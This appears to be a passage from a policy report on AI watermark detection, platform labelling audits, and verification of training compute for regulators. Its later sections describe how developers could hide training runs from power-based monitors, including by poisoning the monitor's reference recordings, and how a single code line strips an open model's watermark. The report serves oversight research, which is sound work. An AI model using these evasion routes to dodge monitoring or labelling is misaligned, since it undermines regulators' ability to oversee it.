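A detector needs a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more marked text but also flags more unmarked text. Delbianco and colleagues use a bound that holds the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked passages that the detector wrongly flags, at or below a chosen limit α. For a passage of n tokens, the average score must exceed 0.5 by more than

√( ln(1/α) ÷ 2n )

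With 200 tokens and a limit of 1 percent, this comes to about 0.107. If the watermark raises the average by 0.15, a typical unedited passage of that length passes.

Suppose somebody replaces 10 percent of the tokens at random. Each score depends on the scored token and the four before it, so it survives only if all five are unchanged, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The detector cannot identify the damaged scores, so they stay in the average as coin tosses, and the expected excess falls to 0.15 × 0.59, or about 0.089.

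| | Unedited | 10 percent of tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Expected excess over 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.089 |
| Excess needed at 200 tokens | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Typical 200-token passage | Watermark found | Inconclusive |
| Length at which a typical passage reaches the threshold | about 102 tokens | about 293 tokens |
| Length at which the detector misses at most 5 percent | about 334 tokens | about 958 tokens |

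The edited passage's low score is inconclusive because the text may never have had the mark, or editing may have weakened it. Even at 293 tokens, roughly half of such passages would still score too low for detection.

This bound is cautious. A standard approximation puts the threshold for 200 tokens at about 0.082, which a typical edited passage would just pass, though about four in ten would not. But a bias of 0.15 is generous. Delbianco and colleagues simulated two kinds of text, with average biases of 0.095 and 0.047. At either level, a typical 200-token passage would miss the 0.107 threshold even before editing.

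In the simulation, the detector can give three answers. It compares a passage's score with the scores of stored passages known to be marked or unmarked. If the score is typical only of marked text, the answer is "watermark supported". If it is typical only of unmarked text, the answer is "not supported". Otherwise the result is inconclusive. When passages were 200 tokens long and 10 percent of the tokens had been replaced, the detector supported the watermark in only 24 percent of marked passages, and about two-thirds were inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, it supported the watermark in 90 percent.

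These findings would help an authority reading a company's test results. A company that assumes its detector can ignore the damaged scores will claim that the detector tolerates about twice as much editing as it really does. For texts of 4,000 tokens, that assumption gives a limit of 36 percent of tokens replaced, when the true limit is about 20 percent.

The other concerns the stored passages. When the researchers compared edited texts with unedited stored passages, the detector returned "not supported" for 80 to 99.8 percent of marked texts, against an intended error rate of 10 percent. A company could therefore report excellent test results on fresh output even if its detector fails on text people have edited before posting.

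OpenAI's published results for its own text watermark, textGrain, show the same pattern. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages with a false-positive target of 1 percent. *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* (Desmarais) gives 95 percent for 400-token passages. In a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing 10 percent of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing a quarter of them cut it to 17 percent. If each score depends on five tokens, replacing a quarter of the tokens in a passage leaves about 24 percent of the signal, so a drop this large is unsurprising.

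### Testing the method on other models

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 caused a lot of anger. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and many complained that the watermark would spoil code. A tool that claimed to remove it collected more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. People also made the contradictory claims that the mark was trivial to remove and that nobody could escape it.

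Nemecek and colleagues could not test Claude itself, because users cannot switch the watermark off to compare. Instead they ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they produced three answers:

- one with the watermark
- one without it, from the same random seed (the starting number for the model's random choices)
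- another without it, from a different seed

The two unmarked answers show how much a model's writing varies even without a watermark. The researchers did the same with 364 programming problems, making ten attempts at each, and decided in advance how large a difference would count as real.

They found no loss of quality in prose. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, changed by 0.3 percent on each model, while changing the seed alone moved it by 1.5 percent on Llama. Another model, used as a judge, gave the watermarked answers a win rate of 50.1 percent on Gemma and 51.5 percent on Llama. These win rates are weaker evidence than a panel of readers would have been, because people might notice things that a model misses.

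| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes its tests, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code that passes its tests, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

The detection figures assume a false-positive rate of 1 percent. For code, the detector did little better than guessing. Between 25 and 31 percent of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

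The complaint about code was therefore mostly wrong, at least for this method. Llama lost about three points, and the researchers could not quite rule out a loss of more than five. Nemecek and colleagues argue that weak detection in code leaves providers short of their Article 50 obligations, but the European Commission's guidelines exempt source code from marking, so weak detection there is not obviously a breach.

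In the largest test of quality, Google compared user ratings on about 20 million live Gemini responses, with and without the watermark, and found no statistically significant difference. Google ran the test itself and published only overall results. It also used a setting that leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged for any single answer, so equal ratings were expected. A possible drawback of that setting is that repeated answers to the same question become more alike if the watermark key never changes.

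At 200 tokens, OpenAI reports 80 percent detection for textGrain, and Nemecek and colleagues measured 39 percent for SynthID-Text. The two tests used different models, questions and detectors, and textGrain lets a developer decide how much of the model's freedom of choice to give up for a stronger signal. The figures therefore don't show that textGrain is twice as good.

### Three kinds of claim

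Nemecek and colleagues sorted what Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and their critics say about text watermarks by what it would take to settle each point.

Anyone can test some of Anthropic's claims about the watermark with public tools. The company says the watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens. A user can inspect the text character by character and read the token count in the developer interface, and people who have checked so far have found nothing that contradicts these claims. Anyone can also test the published method on an open-weight model, as these researchers did.

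Testers need the company's help to check other claims. To find out whether Claude writes as well with the watermark as without it, they need matched samples of both. They also need access to the real detector to learn how often it flags a person's own writing after Claude has edited it. Only the company can say whether it switches the mark off where the model has little choice of words, and for what share of its output.

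A third group of claims cannot be tested until new institutions exist. Anthropic says that nobody can trace a watermark to a customer, but a company could give each customer a separate key and later check which key fits a text. The text would look the same either way, so no outside experiment could tell this arrangement from a single shared key. An auditor would have to examine how the company creates, stores and assigns its keys.

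The researchers want companies to publish their settings, matched samples and a detector that shows its score. They also call for accredited auditors, a common test protocol and a shared way to query every company's detector. They argue that the samples would cost little to produce, so companies that withhold them do so by choice. The case for matched samples is persuasive, but a public detector that shows its exact score is riskier, because it helps attackers more than one that only answers yes or no. Giving scores only to accredited testers would avoid most of that risk.

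In the EU, the AI Office may be able to make some progress on the third group, because it can demand documents about a company's keys and appoint outside auditors. It would have a reason to ask, since the Commission thinks marks should not involve information about who created the content.

### Who can use a detector now

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the text detector as in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some companies that must check their own output. The public can use only a free checker for the signed metadata that Claude attaches to files.

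OpenAI has a similar policy. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that access to OpenAI's text detector starts with "approved researchers and expert organizations". OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says anyone can already use its tools for images and audio.

Google has opened its SynthID Detector, which can find marks from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, to the public, according to Gameblog's *L'Europe impose mercredi deux règles aux IA comme ChatGPT et Claude* (2026). OpenAI uses SynthID for images and audio but textGrain for text, so the tool presumably cannot identify ChatGPT's writing. Gameblog adds that no tool detects every company's marks.

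*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and former OpenAI researcher who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, was "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. The Code of Practice allows companies to restrict access to their text detectors for now, but Delbianco and colleagues point out that this creates an awkward incentive, because the company that benefits from restricting access also decides how much to invest in a better detector.

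Companies also differ in which text they mark. Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and has extended the watermark to many older models. For six of those, the watermark may fail if a developer changes the settings that control how random the output is. New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to mark text by default for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, but to leave the mark off by default for developers who build on its models, wherever they are. A tester with an ordinary ChatGPT account in Paris could therefore find marks on all its text, while a French start-up's app built on the same model produced unmarked text.

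### Audits that count labels

An auditor who looks for labels doesn't need a key. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), an earlier study by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, three of the researchers behind the upload experiment of September 2026, examined 50 image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. *Policy & Internet* has since published a version under the title *Missing the Mark* (2026). Article 50 did not yet apply, so none of the companies was breaking it, but the result gives regulators a baseline.

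Rijsbosch and colleagues reviewed several earlier platform audits and then ran two of their own. The earlier audits include two from 2025 by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, one by the researcher Kuipers, and one by the publication Indicator. The table lists the earlier results alongside those of the new upload experiment.

| Audit | What it looked at | Share labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | AI-made posts among top search results for common hashtags | About half on TikTok, under a quarter on Instagram |
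| AI Forensics, August 2025 | Posts from automated AI accounts on TikTok | Under half, with 1% labelled by TikTok itself |
| Kuipers, 2025 | Posts with AI hashtags | 52% on YouTube Shorts, 38% on TikTok |
| Indicator, 2026 | Uploads made with Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models | About 50% on YouTube, a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads from ten AI tools | 82% on Instagram, 63% on YouTube, 59% on TikTok, 41% on X |

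These numbers suggest some improvement, but they don't form a trend line because the studies used different methods. The AI Forensics and Kuipers audits examined posts that other people had made, and most of the labels on those posts came from the uploaders. In the upload experiments, the testers added no labels, so any label came from the platform.

In the new upload experiment, results also depended heavily on which tool made the file. Platforms labelled Gemini's files in all seven uploads, but labelled files from Kling, a Chinese video and image generator, in only one of seven. Kling's files also carried metadata, but it did not follow the C2PA standard, which may explain the difference. A regulator who tested only the best-known American tools would overestimate how well platforms label AI-generated files.

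#### Deepfakes already in circulation

Uploads show what a platform does with a new file of known origin, but most posts have a less clear history. In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They used 15 keywords connected with public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five about AI.

Three of them then examined a random subset of 500 posts, using the European Commission's definition of a deepfake. They judged 177 posts to be fully or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of these to be deepfakes. Of the 43 deepfakes found through the risk keywords, 14 (33 percent) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the subset had a median of 160,000 views.

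The platforms' recommendation systems chose what the researchers saw, so the posts were not a random sample. Even if they had been, with only 43 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 48 percent. Pairs of coders also reached only moderate to substantial agreement in their judgments before they discussed their differences. Five posts they had marked as unclear or as showing no signs of AI turned out to carry a platform's AI label, so the 33 percent covers only the fakes that careful people can still recognise.

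The figure is not a rate of lawbreaking either, because the Digital Services Act does not strictly require platforms to label deepfakes, and in August most generators still had until December to start marking their output. The finding still matters to regulators because it concerns the content that marking rules are meant to help with.

### A routine sampling programme

One-off audits become out of date as soon as a company changes its model. A market surveillance authority could repeat them on a schedule, much as food inspectors do. A workable programme would look like this:

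1. **List the channels.** For each company, the authority lists every way to obtain output, including the consumer app, the developer interface, cloud partners and products built by other firms.
2. **Generate samples.** Inspectors use ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise, vary the settings, and record each session as proof of origin.
3. **Edit copies.** They apply the same changes to every company's output, such as 10 percent synonyms, a paraphrase, a translation, a screenshot and compression.
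4. **Add controls.** They mix in genuine photographs and human writing. Text published before a company began watermarking is a safe choice because it cannot contain the mark.
5. **Query the detector.** They submit everything in random order and keep the signed results.
6. **Post files.** They upload some of the images and videos to the main platforms, record the labels after 24 hours, download the posts, and check which marks remain.

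The samples need to be much larger than those in academic audits. If a detector flags none of 300 human-written passages, the authority can be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate is below 1 percent. To measure a detection rate of about 80 percent to within three points, it needs about 700 marked passages. Testing all 24 official EU languages at two lengths, 200 and 400 tokens, therefore takes 33,600 marked passages, or about 10 million tokens. Generating that much text is cheap, but finding reliable human-written passages to use as controls in Maltese or Irish will probably take more effort.

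The platform tests are slower because a person or a script has to post each file. To detect an improvement from 60 to 70 percent between two rounds, an authority would need about 350 uploads per platform in each round. Rijsbosch and colleagues used at most 17. They deleted each post after a day so that few people would see it, and a regulator should do the same.

If one channel had a bad result, the authority would know which settings and logs to demand from the company. But sampling alone can't show that every other customer received output from the same software, because that requires evidence from the computers that run the model.

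#### Measuring a whole platform

Susser and colleagues think that watermarks are better suited to estimating how much of a body of content came from a particular model than to judging single items. They compare this with testing wastewater, which shows how far a disease has spread in a town without identifying who is ill. A review site, for example, could run a detector over all its reviews and estimate what share came from the model.

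The estimate has to allow for errors in both directions:

(share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the detector flags 6 percent of reviews and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If it catches 40 percent of marked reviews, the formula gives a true share of about 13 percent. If it catches 80 percent, the share is about 6 percent. Even a population estimate therefore requires knowing how much people edit their text before posting, and the sampling programme would provide that information only for the edits it simulates. The estimate would also miss text from models without a watermark.

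### What a detector result proves

Detection errors that average out over thousands of samples can do serious harm when a detector is used to accuse one person. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of about 400 tokens, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them with its watermark on. If nobody edits the text, OpenAI's figures imply that the detector finds 92 of the 100. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it also flags nine of the other 900, so about 9 percent of the flagged students are innocent. If the students who used ChatGPT replace a quarter of the words with synonyms, the detector finds only 17 of the 100 but still flags nine innocent students, so more than a third of the accusations are wrong.

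A stricter threshold would reduce false accusations, but it requires longer texts. Under the bound that Delbianco and colleagues use, cutting the false-positive rate from one in a hundred to one in a million triples the length a typical passage needs. An unedited passage with a bias of 0.15 would need about 307 tokens instead of 102. This could be worthwhile for a court, but many emails and product reviews would be too short to test.

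Anthropic warns that even a correct match shows only that Claude may have processed the text. A person may have written the original and asked Claude to translate it. Delbianco and colleagues insist that a report should never turn the score into a probability that AI wrote the passage. They also want the rules to forbid testing many documents, or many versions of one document, in search of a match, because this will eventually produce a false one.

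These errors do not affect all writers equally. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of students who were all allowed the same AI help with their essays. Essays by non-native English speakers had stronger watermark signals because the AI changed more of their text. At a standard threshold, a detector working as designed would flag more of the students who had needed more help with grammar, although they had followed the same rules.

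Language affects detection in other ways:

- Models often split Chinese or Arabic text into more tokens than the equivalent English, so the same content can produce a different score.
- When someone translates marked text into another language, detection can fall almost to chance.
- In AudioMarkBench, a test of audio watermarks across 25 languages, some alterations produced more false positives for women's voices than for men's.

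Researchers rarely look for such differences. *Who Gets Flagged?* reviews seven major collections of watermark tests, of which only AudioMarkBench reports results by language or population group. For images, the paper reports no known published study on whether detection varies with cultural content or the people shown.

A detector's overall detection rate can hide poor performance in some languages. If 90 percent of the test passages are in English and the detector finds 95 percent of those, but only 45 percent of the passages in other languages, the overall rate is still 90 percent. One proposal is therefore to report false positives and missed marks separately for each language and group, which is easy to add to a sampling programme. Setting a different threshold for each group of writers would be harder to justify, because the person running the detector would have to know the writer's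 background.

Simon Cole, a criminologist who studies forensic science, told New University that it would be misleading to present a detector's result as a finding that "this person used AI". He thinks courts could still admit watermark evidence if lawyers present it carefully, but should demand independent evidence of the detector's accuracy. The accused may also want to repeat the test or examine the algorithm, and the company may refuse, citing trade secrets. Under the current access rules, a student accused because of a result from Claude's detector could not run the detector on the same essay.

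The authority has a stronger case against a provider because it made the samples itself. It knows where each one came from and can prove a pattern without relying on any single result. The provider also cannot complain that it had no chance to test the detector, since it controls it. The provider can still argue that better detection isn't feasible. If the authority shows that a company's detector finds 39 percent of 200-token passages, the company may answer that no one's watermark can be detected reliably in short texts. To reply, the authority would need competitors' results on the same test.

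## Overseeing training runs and data centres

Governments have started to collect information about the computers behind AI models, which regulators cannot examine by sampling a model's outputs. They collect it mostly to find out who is training very powerful models, and much less of it helps enforce labelling rules.

During training, thousands of chips run for weeks to adjust a model's parameters. Companies usually add marks to the output later, at inference, when the trained model answers users, and they can switch marking on or off without retraining the model. A record of a training run would therefore not show whether output carries marks, unless the developer had trained the watermark into the parameters.

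Regulators also can't use training records to determine who has to mark output, at least in the EU and California, where the marking duty has no compute threshold. The records would matter if a legislature limited the duty to the largest developers, as frontier safety laws do with their own requirements.

### How quickly a cluster crosses a threshold

Training compute is the product of four numbers:

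chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 35 percent utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ a day.

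| Chips | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Total after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.3 days | 33 days | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | 33 days | 331 days | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

These times depend heavily on utilisation. The larger cluster would reach 10²⁶ in 23 days at 50 percent and 58 days at 20 percent. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the length of the run could easily misjudge whether a run near the threshold had crossed it.

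### The American reporting rule that stalled

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, proposed regular reports on the largest AI projects. The text in the Federal Register (2024) had two triggers:

- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast links (more than 300 gigabits per second) between its machines

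The example cluster of 100,000 chips is exactly at the limit for the second trigger, so one more chip would make it reportable. A cluster of 10,000 would be far below that limit but could still complete a reportable run in 11 months. BIS counts multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, so a company that counted them as one would report half the true total.

American companies and anyone else in the United States would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they had crossed either threshold or planned to within six months. The duty to report plans was needed because a 33-day run can begin and end between two quarterly deadlines. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of safety tests, with 30 days to reply. BIS thought no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

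The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the military. The Act lets the government demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of industrial capacity. BIS argued that arms makers would build the new models into their products, so the government had to know which models existed and how reliable they were. BIS had a stronger legal basis than the FCC had for the broadcast flag, because Congress had expressly granted the power to demand reports. But that power is for gathering information, so BIS could hardly have used it to order companies to watermark anything. The companies' answers would also have been confidential, so outside researchers could not have compared them with what the companies' products do.

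BIS collected information once, through a mandatory survey it sent on 26 January 2024, but the quarterly reports never began. The Biden administration left office without publishing a final rule, and some Republicans in Congress thought the administration was misusing the Defense Production Act (Robusto, *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*). President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on his first day, 20 January 2025. The rulemaking and the submission of safety test results stopped that day, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. A second order (Federal Register, 2025) told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions taken under the old order that conflicted with the new policy.

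### Thresholds in force and in Congress

The EU already has a rule like the one BIS proposed, with a compute threshold one-tenth as high. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since the example cluster passes 10²⁵ FLOP on its fourth day and developers normally plan runs well in advance, the notice will often be due before training starts. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite its size, and the Commission can designate other models as posing such risks on different criteria.

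On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, published by the Commission, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers for cases where these fail. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks.

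The European Commission can demand access to everything the company's own employees can reach. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, lists source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which is useful for tests the company might otherwise learn to recognise.

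The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares three American state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all use the higher threshold and define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All three reserve their heavier duties for developers with large revenues. New York and Illinois also require these large developers to keep current ownership information on file with a state agency, which gives those states a list of companies but no measurement of their training runs.

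The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, would also use a threshold of 10²⁶. The House text counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including work a developer does on someone else's model. Without that provision, a company could split one large run into stages that each stay below the threshold.

The Under Secretary who would administer the bill could raise the threshold but not lower it. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so if a dangerous model someday needs only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

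### How to check what a developer reports

All these rules start from the developer's own account, and checking it requires comparing it with the hardware. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to confirm that declared work happened as described and met the rules, and also rule out undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper is about agreements between states that may be determined to cheat, and it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

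| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Maturity | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Who has enough chips for a large run | What the chips do, and older chips nobody can trace | Partial records exist | Purchase volumes |
| Cloud customer records | Who rents a lot of computing, and for how long | Developers with their own data centres, and customers who split orders | Billing data exist, but the US reporting rule stalled | Customers' identities and plans |
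| Satellite images and grid data | Large sites and their rough capacity | What a site computes, and scattered hardware | Researchers use them now | Very few |
| Power measurements | Whether chips are probably training | Which model, on what data | Simulations and tests on single chips | The timing of runs |
| On-site inspection | Chip counts and conflicting accounts from staff | Software that looks the same from outside | Long practice in arms control | Whatever inspectors see or hear |
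| Hardware-signed logs | Which software or weights a chip held | Chips without the feature, and flaws in it | Some components are common, but the full system is not built | Weights and code, unless the log stores only hashes |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work happened as described | Undeclared work | Research | Data, code and weights |

#### Chips, customers and electricity

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that the countries that make advanced chips track each one, so that nobody can collect a large undeclared stock. The method works best for future sales. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features the method needs, and governments may be unable to locate some of them.

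Cloud companies could track how much computing each customer uses without looking at the customer's code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the cloud company adds up chip-hours and triggers warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. On chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours at full speed and 79 million at 35 percent utilisation. A warning at 28 million would catch any customer who did the whole run on such chips with one company, however efficiently. It would also flag a customer who had used the same hours to serve a popular chatbot. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models, but Robusto notes that it never finished the rule.

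The largest sites are hard to conceal, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), because their power use shows up in grid data and their buildings in satellite images. Scattered hardware is easier to miss. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that climate simulation or financial modelling can also keep a site busy for weeks, so electricity totals, like satellite images, cannot show on their own that a site is training AI.

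More detailed power readings may distinguish training from other work. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips repeatedly compute at the same time and then exchange results, so the whole site's power consumption rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built software that follows this rhythm as its speed drifts. In tests on simulated power data, assuming a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

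They then simulated eight ways of hiding a run, and only one worked well, which was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, this method also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to train the model equally well, which would stretch a 33-day run on the example cluster to between two and four months. These results are promising for a cheap instrument that reveals very little about the model, but nobody has yet published a test at a real data centre.

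#### Inspections, signed logs and repeated work

Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and question staff. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia let Americans inspect its missiles at random, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists challenge inspections among the ways to verify what chips do. But a visitor learns very little by looking at a running server because, as Shavit observes, training a beneficial model and training a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

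Under his proposal, the chips' built-in software would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in memory, and hardware security features would prove that nobody had tampered with that software. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick chips at random and ask for the transcript that explains each fingerprint. A fingerprint without a matching transcript would point to an undeclared run.

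If inspectors choose chips at random, they need to check only a small share of them. A hidden run at the example site would need about 3.7 percent of the chips to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If each of those chips saved at least one fingerprint during the run, checking 80 of the site's 100,000 chips at random would give the inspector a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip used in the run.

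A transcript could still be false, so the inspector repeats part of the training. The inspector starts from one saved version of the model, trains it on the declared data and checks that the result matches the next saved version. This exposes what a developer most wants to protect, so Baker and colleagues suggest doing it on small clusters that both sides have physically secured. They also say it is an unsolved problem that a dishonest developer might design code or data to pass a partial repeat while hiding something else.

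A verifier who repeats work can check only what the operator declares, so the verifier also has to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing. In a 30-day month, the example site has 72 million chip-hours. If the operator can document 60 million and says the chips were idle for the rest, the other 12 million would be enough, at 35 percent utilisation, for a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. A power meter could show whether those chips were idle.

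#### A trial on one chip

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this kind of check on one Nvidia H200 chip, using a current probe clamped to its supply to record 23.4 hours of activity. Earlier studies had used labelled examples to develop software that recognises AI training. According to Kimpson, one of these studies reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43 percent for one method of hiding training that was not among its examples.

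Kimpson reversed the approach with software that learned only what the declared work looked like, either an idle chip or a chip answering users, and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes in which the chip alternated between training and declared work, typically within three seconds.

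The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is excellent for one chip, but if all 100,000 chips in the example had the same rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which is reasonable because a large training run needs thousands of chips.

The recordings of declared work are the monitor's weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, so an inspector would at least notice the mistake. But when he simulated cheating by adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every hidden run of one type and raised no extra alarms on honest work. Running some known training as a test did not reveal the problem, because the monitor still flagged ordinary training.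 Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chip does while they record it. The experiment also used a small model and did not include an operator who adapts to the detector, so its results are a best case for the monitor.

### Proof that the marking step is on

Most of these methods would not help detect a missing watermark. Watermarking a sentence probably adds too little computation to stand out in a power reading, and a server that marks its output looks just like one that does not. But one of the goals Baker and colleagues include, verifying that a model's outputs "were generated as claimed", fits a labelling rule. The claim would be that a given answer came from software with its marking step switched on, and three of the techniques could be adapted to test it.

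With hardware-signed logs, the check would work like this:

1. An auditor reads the software that serves users, confirms that it marks every output it should, and records the software's hash.
2. Whenever a server starts, its hardware computes the hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key stored in the chip.
3. The enforcer compares the signed hash with the audited one.
4. The server signs its answers with a key that only the audited software can use, so the enforcer knows which answers came from it.

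The hash has to cover the settings as well as the code, because otherwise a company could run the audited program with marking turned off. The scheme must also include any separate machine that attaches metadata, which may be an ordinary server without an AI chip. A company could still send its business customers to servers outside the scheme. Data-centre oversight would help a labelling authority detect this, because an inventory of chips and their workloads would show whether the audited servers account for all the inference.

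An enforcer could also take a sample of answers from the company's records and regenerate each one with the declared model, settings and watermark key. A text watermark like Claude's uses the key in place of random numbers, so if the watermark was on, the new answer should match the original almost word for word. If it was off, the two texts would soon diverge. Small numerical differences between chips can also change a word, and Baker and colleagues list controlling these differences among the practical problems of verification. The enforcer would need the model's weights and the watermark key, or a secure cluster that uses them without revealing them.

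A company could keep unmarked answers out of the records it hands over. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that could prevent this, though it is meant to expose undeclared computation. The device would hash and timestamp everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The enforcer could later choose hashes at random and ask for the content behind them. The company could not substitute a marked version, because its hash would be different. The enforcer could then run the watermark detector on the sample to test what customers received, including those on channels where an inspector cannot open an account.

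The sample would also contain people's private conversations, so the detector should probably run on the company's premises and report only its scores. Because source code and very short replies need no mark, the enforcer would have to compare marking rates.

Nobody appears to have tested these methods on watermarks, and Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to evade the chip-based and sensor-based ones until research advances. The cost would be hard to justify for labels alone, but if governments build such systems to monitor dangerous models, adding a check on marking would cost much less.

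The EU comes closest to having a legal basis for such oversight. With access to the hosting infrastructure and the system's live state, an expert could see whether the marking step runs. The Commission can demand this access for models, but the marking duty applies to finished systems, so a company could object that the AI Office was using the power for the wrong purpose. The objection would be weaker if the developer had built the watermark into the model as one of its measures against systemic risk. If the same developer made both the model and the system, the Office can avoid the dispute by demanding access to the system directly.

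Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple and ready to use, although their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. A secret training run might involve a small, carefully chosen team, but switching off a marking step for some customers is ordinary product engineering, and engineers, sales staff and the customers themselves probably know about it.

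## Foreign developers and open-weight models

An engineer can report an employer that switches off its marking step, but there may be no employer to report when the model is open-weight. Anyone can download the model and run it without marking its output, and the company that trained it may be on another continent.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains an image generator and publishes the weights under a free licence. A firm in Texas runs the model on its own servers and sells access through a website, without marking the images. A woman in Bologna uses the website to make a realistic picture of her city under water and posts it on Instagram without a label.

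### Who controls the marking step

The Hangzhou company cannot make the Texas firm mark its output. The software that runs a model, rather than the weights, adds text watermarks like Claude's and most image marks. The developer of a closed model runs that software itself, but anyone who downloads open weights can write their own software that doesn't add a mark.

Disabling the watermark in an open-weight model can take very little effort. The published code of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022, added an invisible watermark to its images. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that a user could remove it by disabling a single line of code.

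The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. Even older models can be a problem for labelling, because a fake only has to fool someone who glances at it while scrolling.

### Marks trained into the weights

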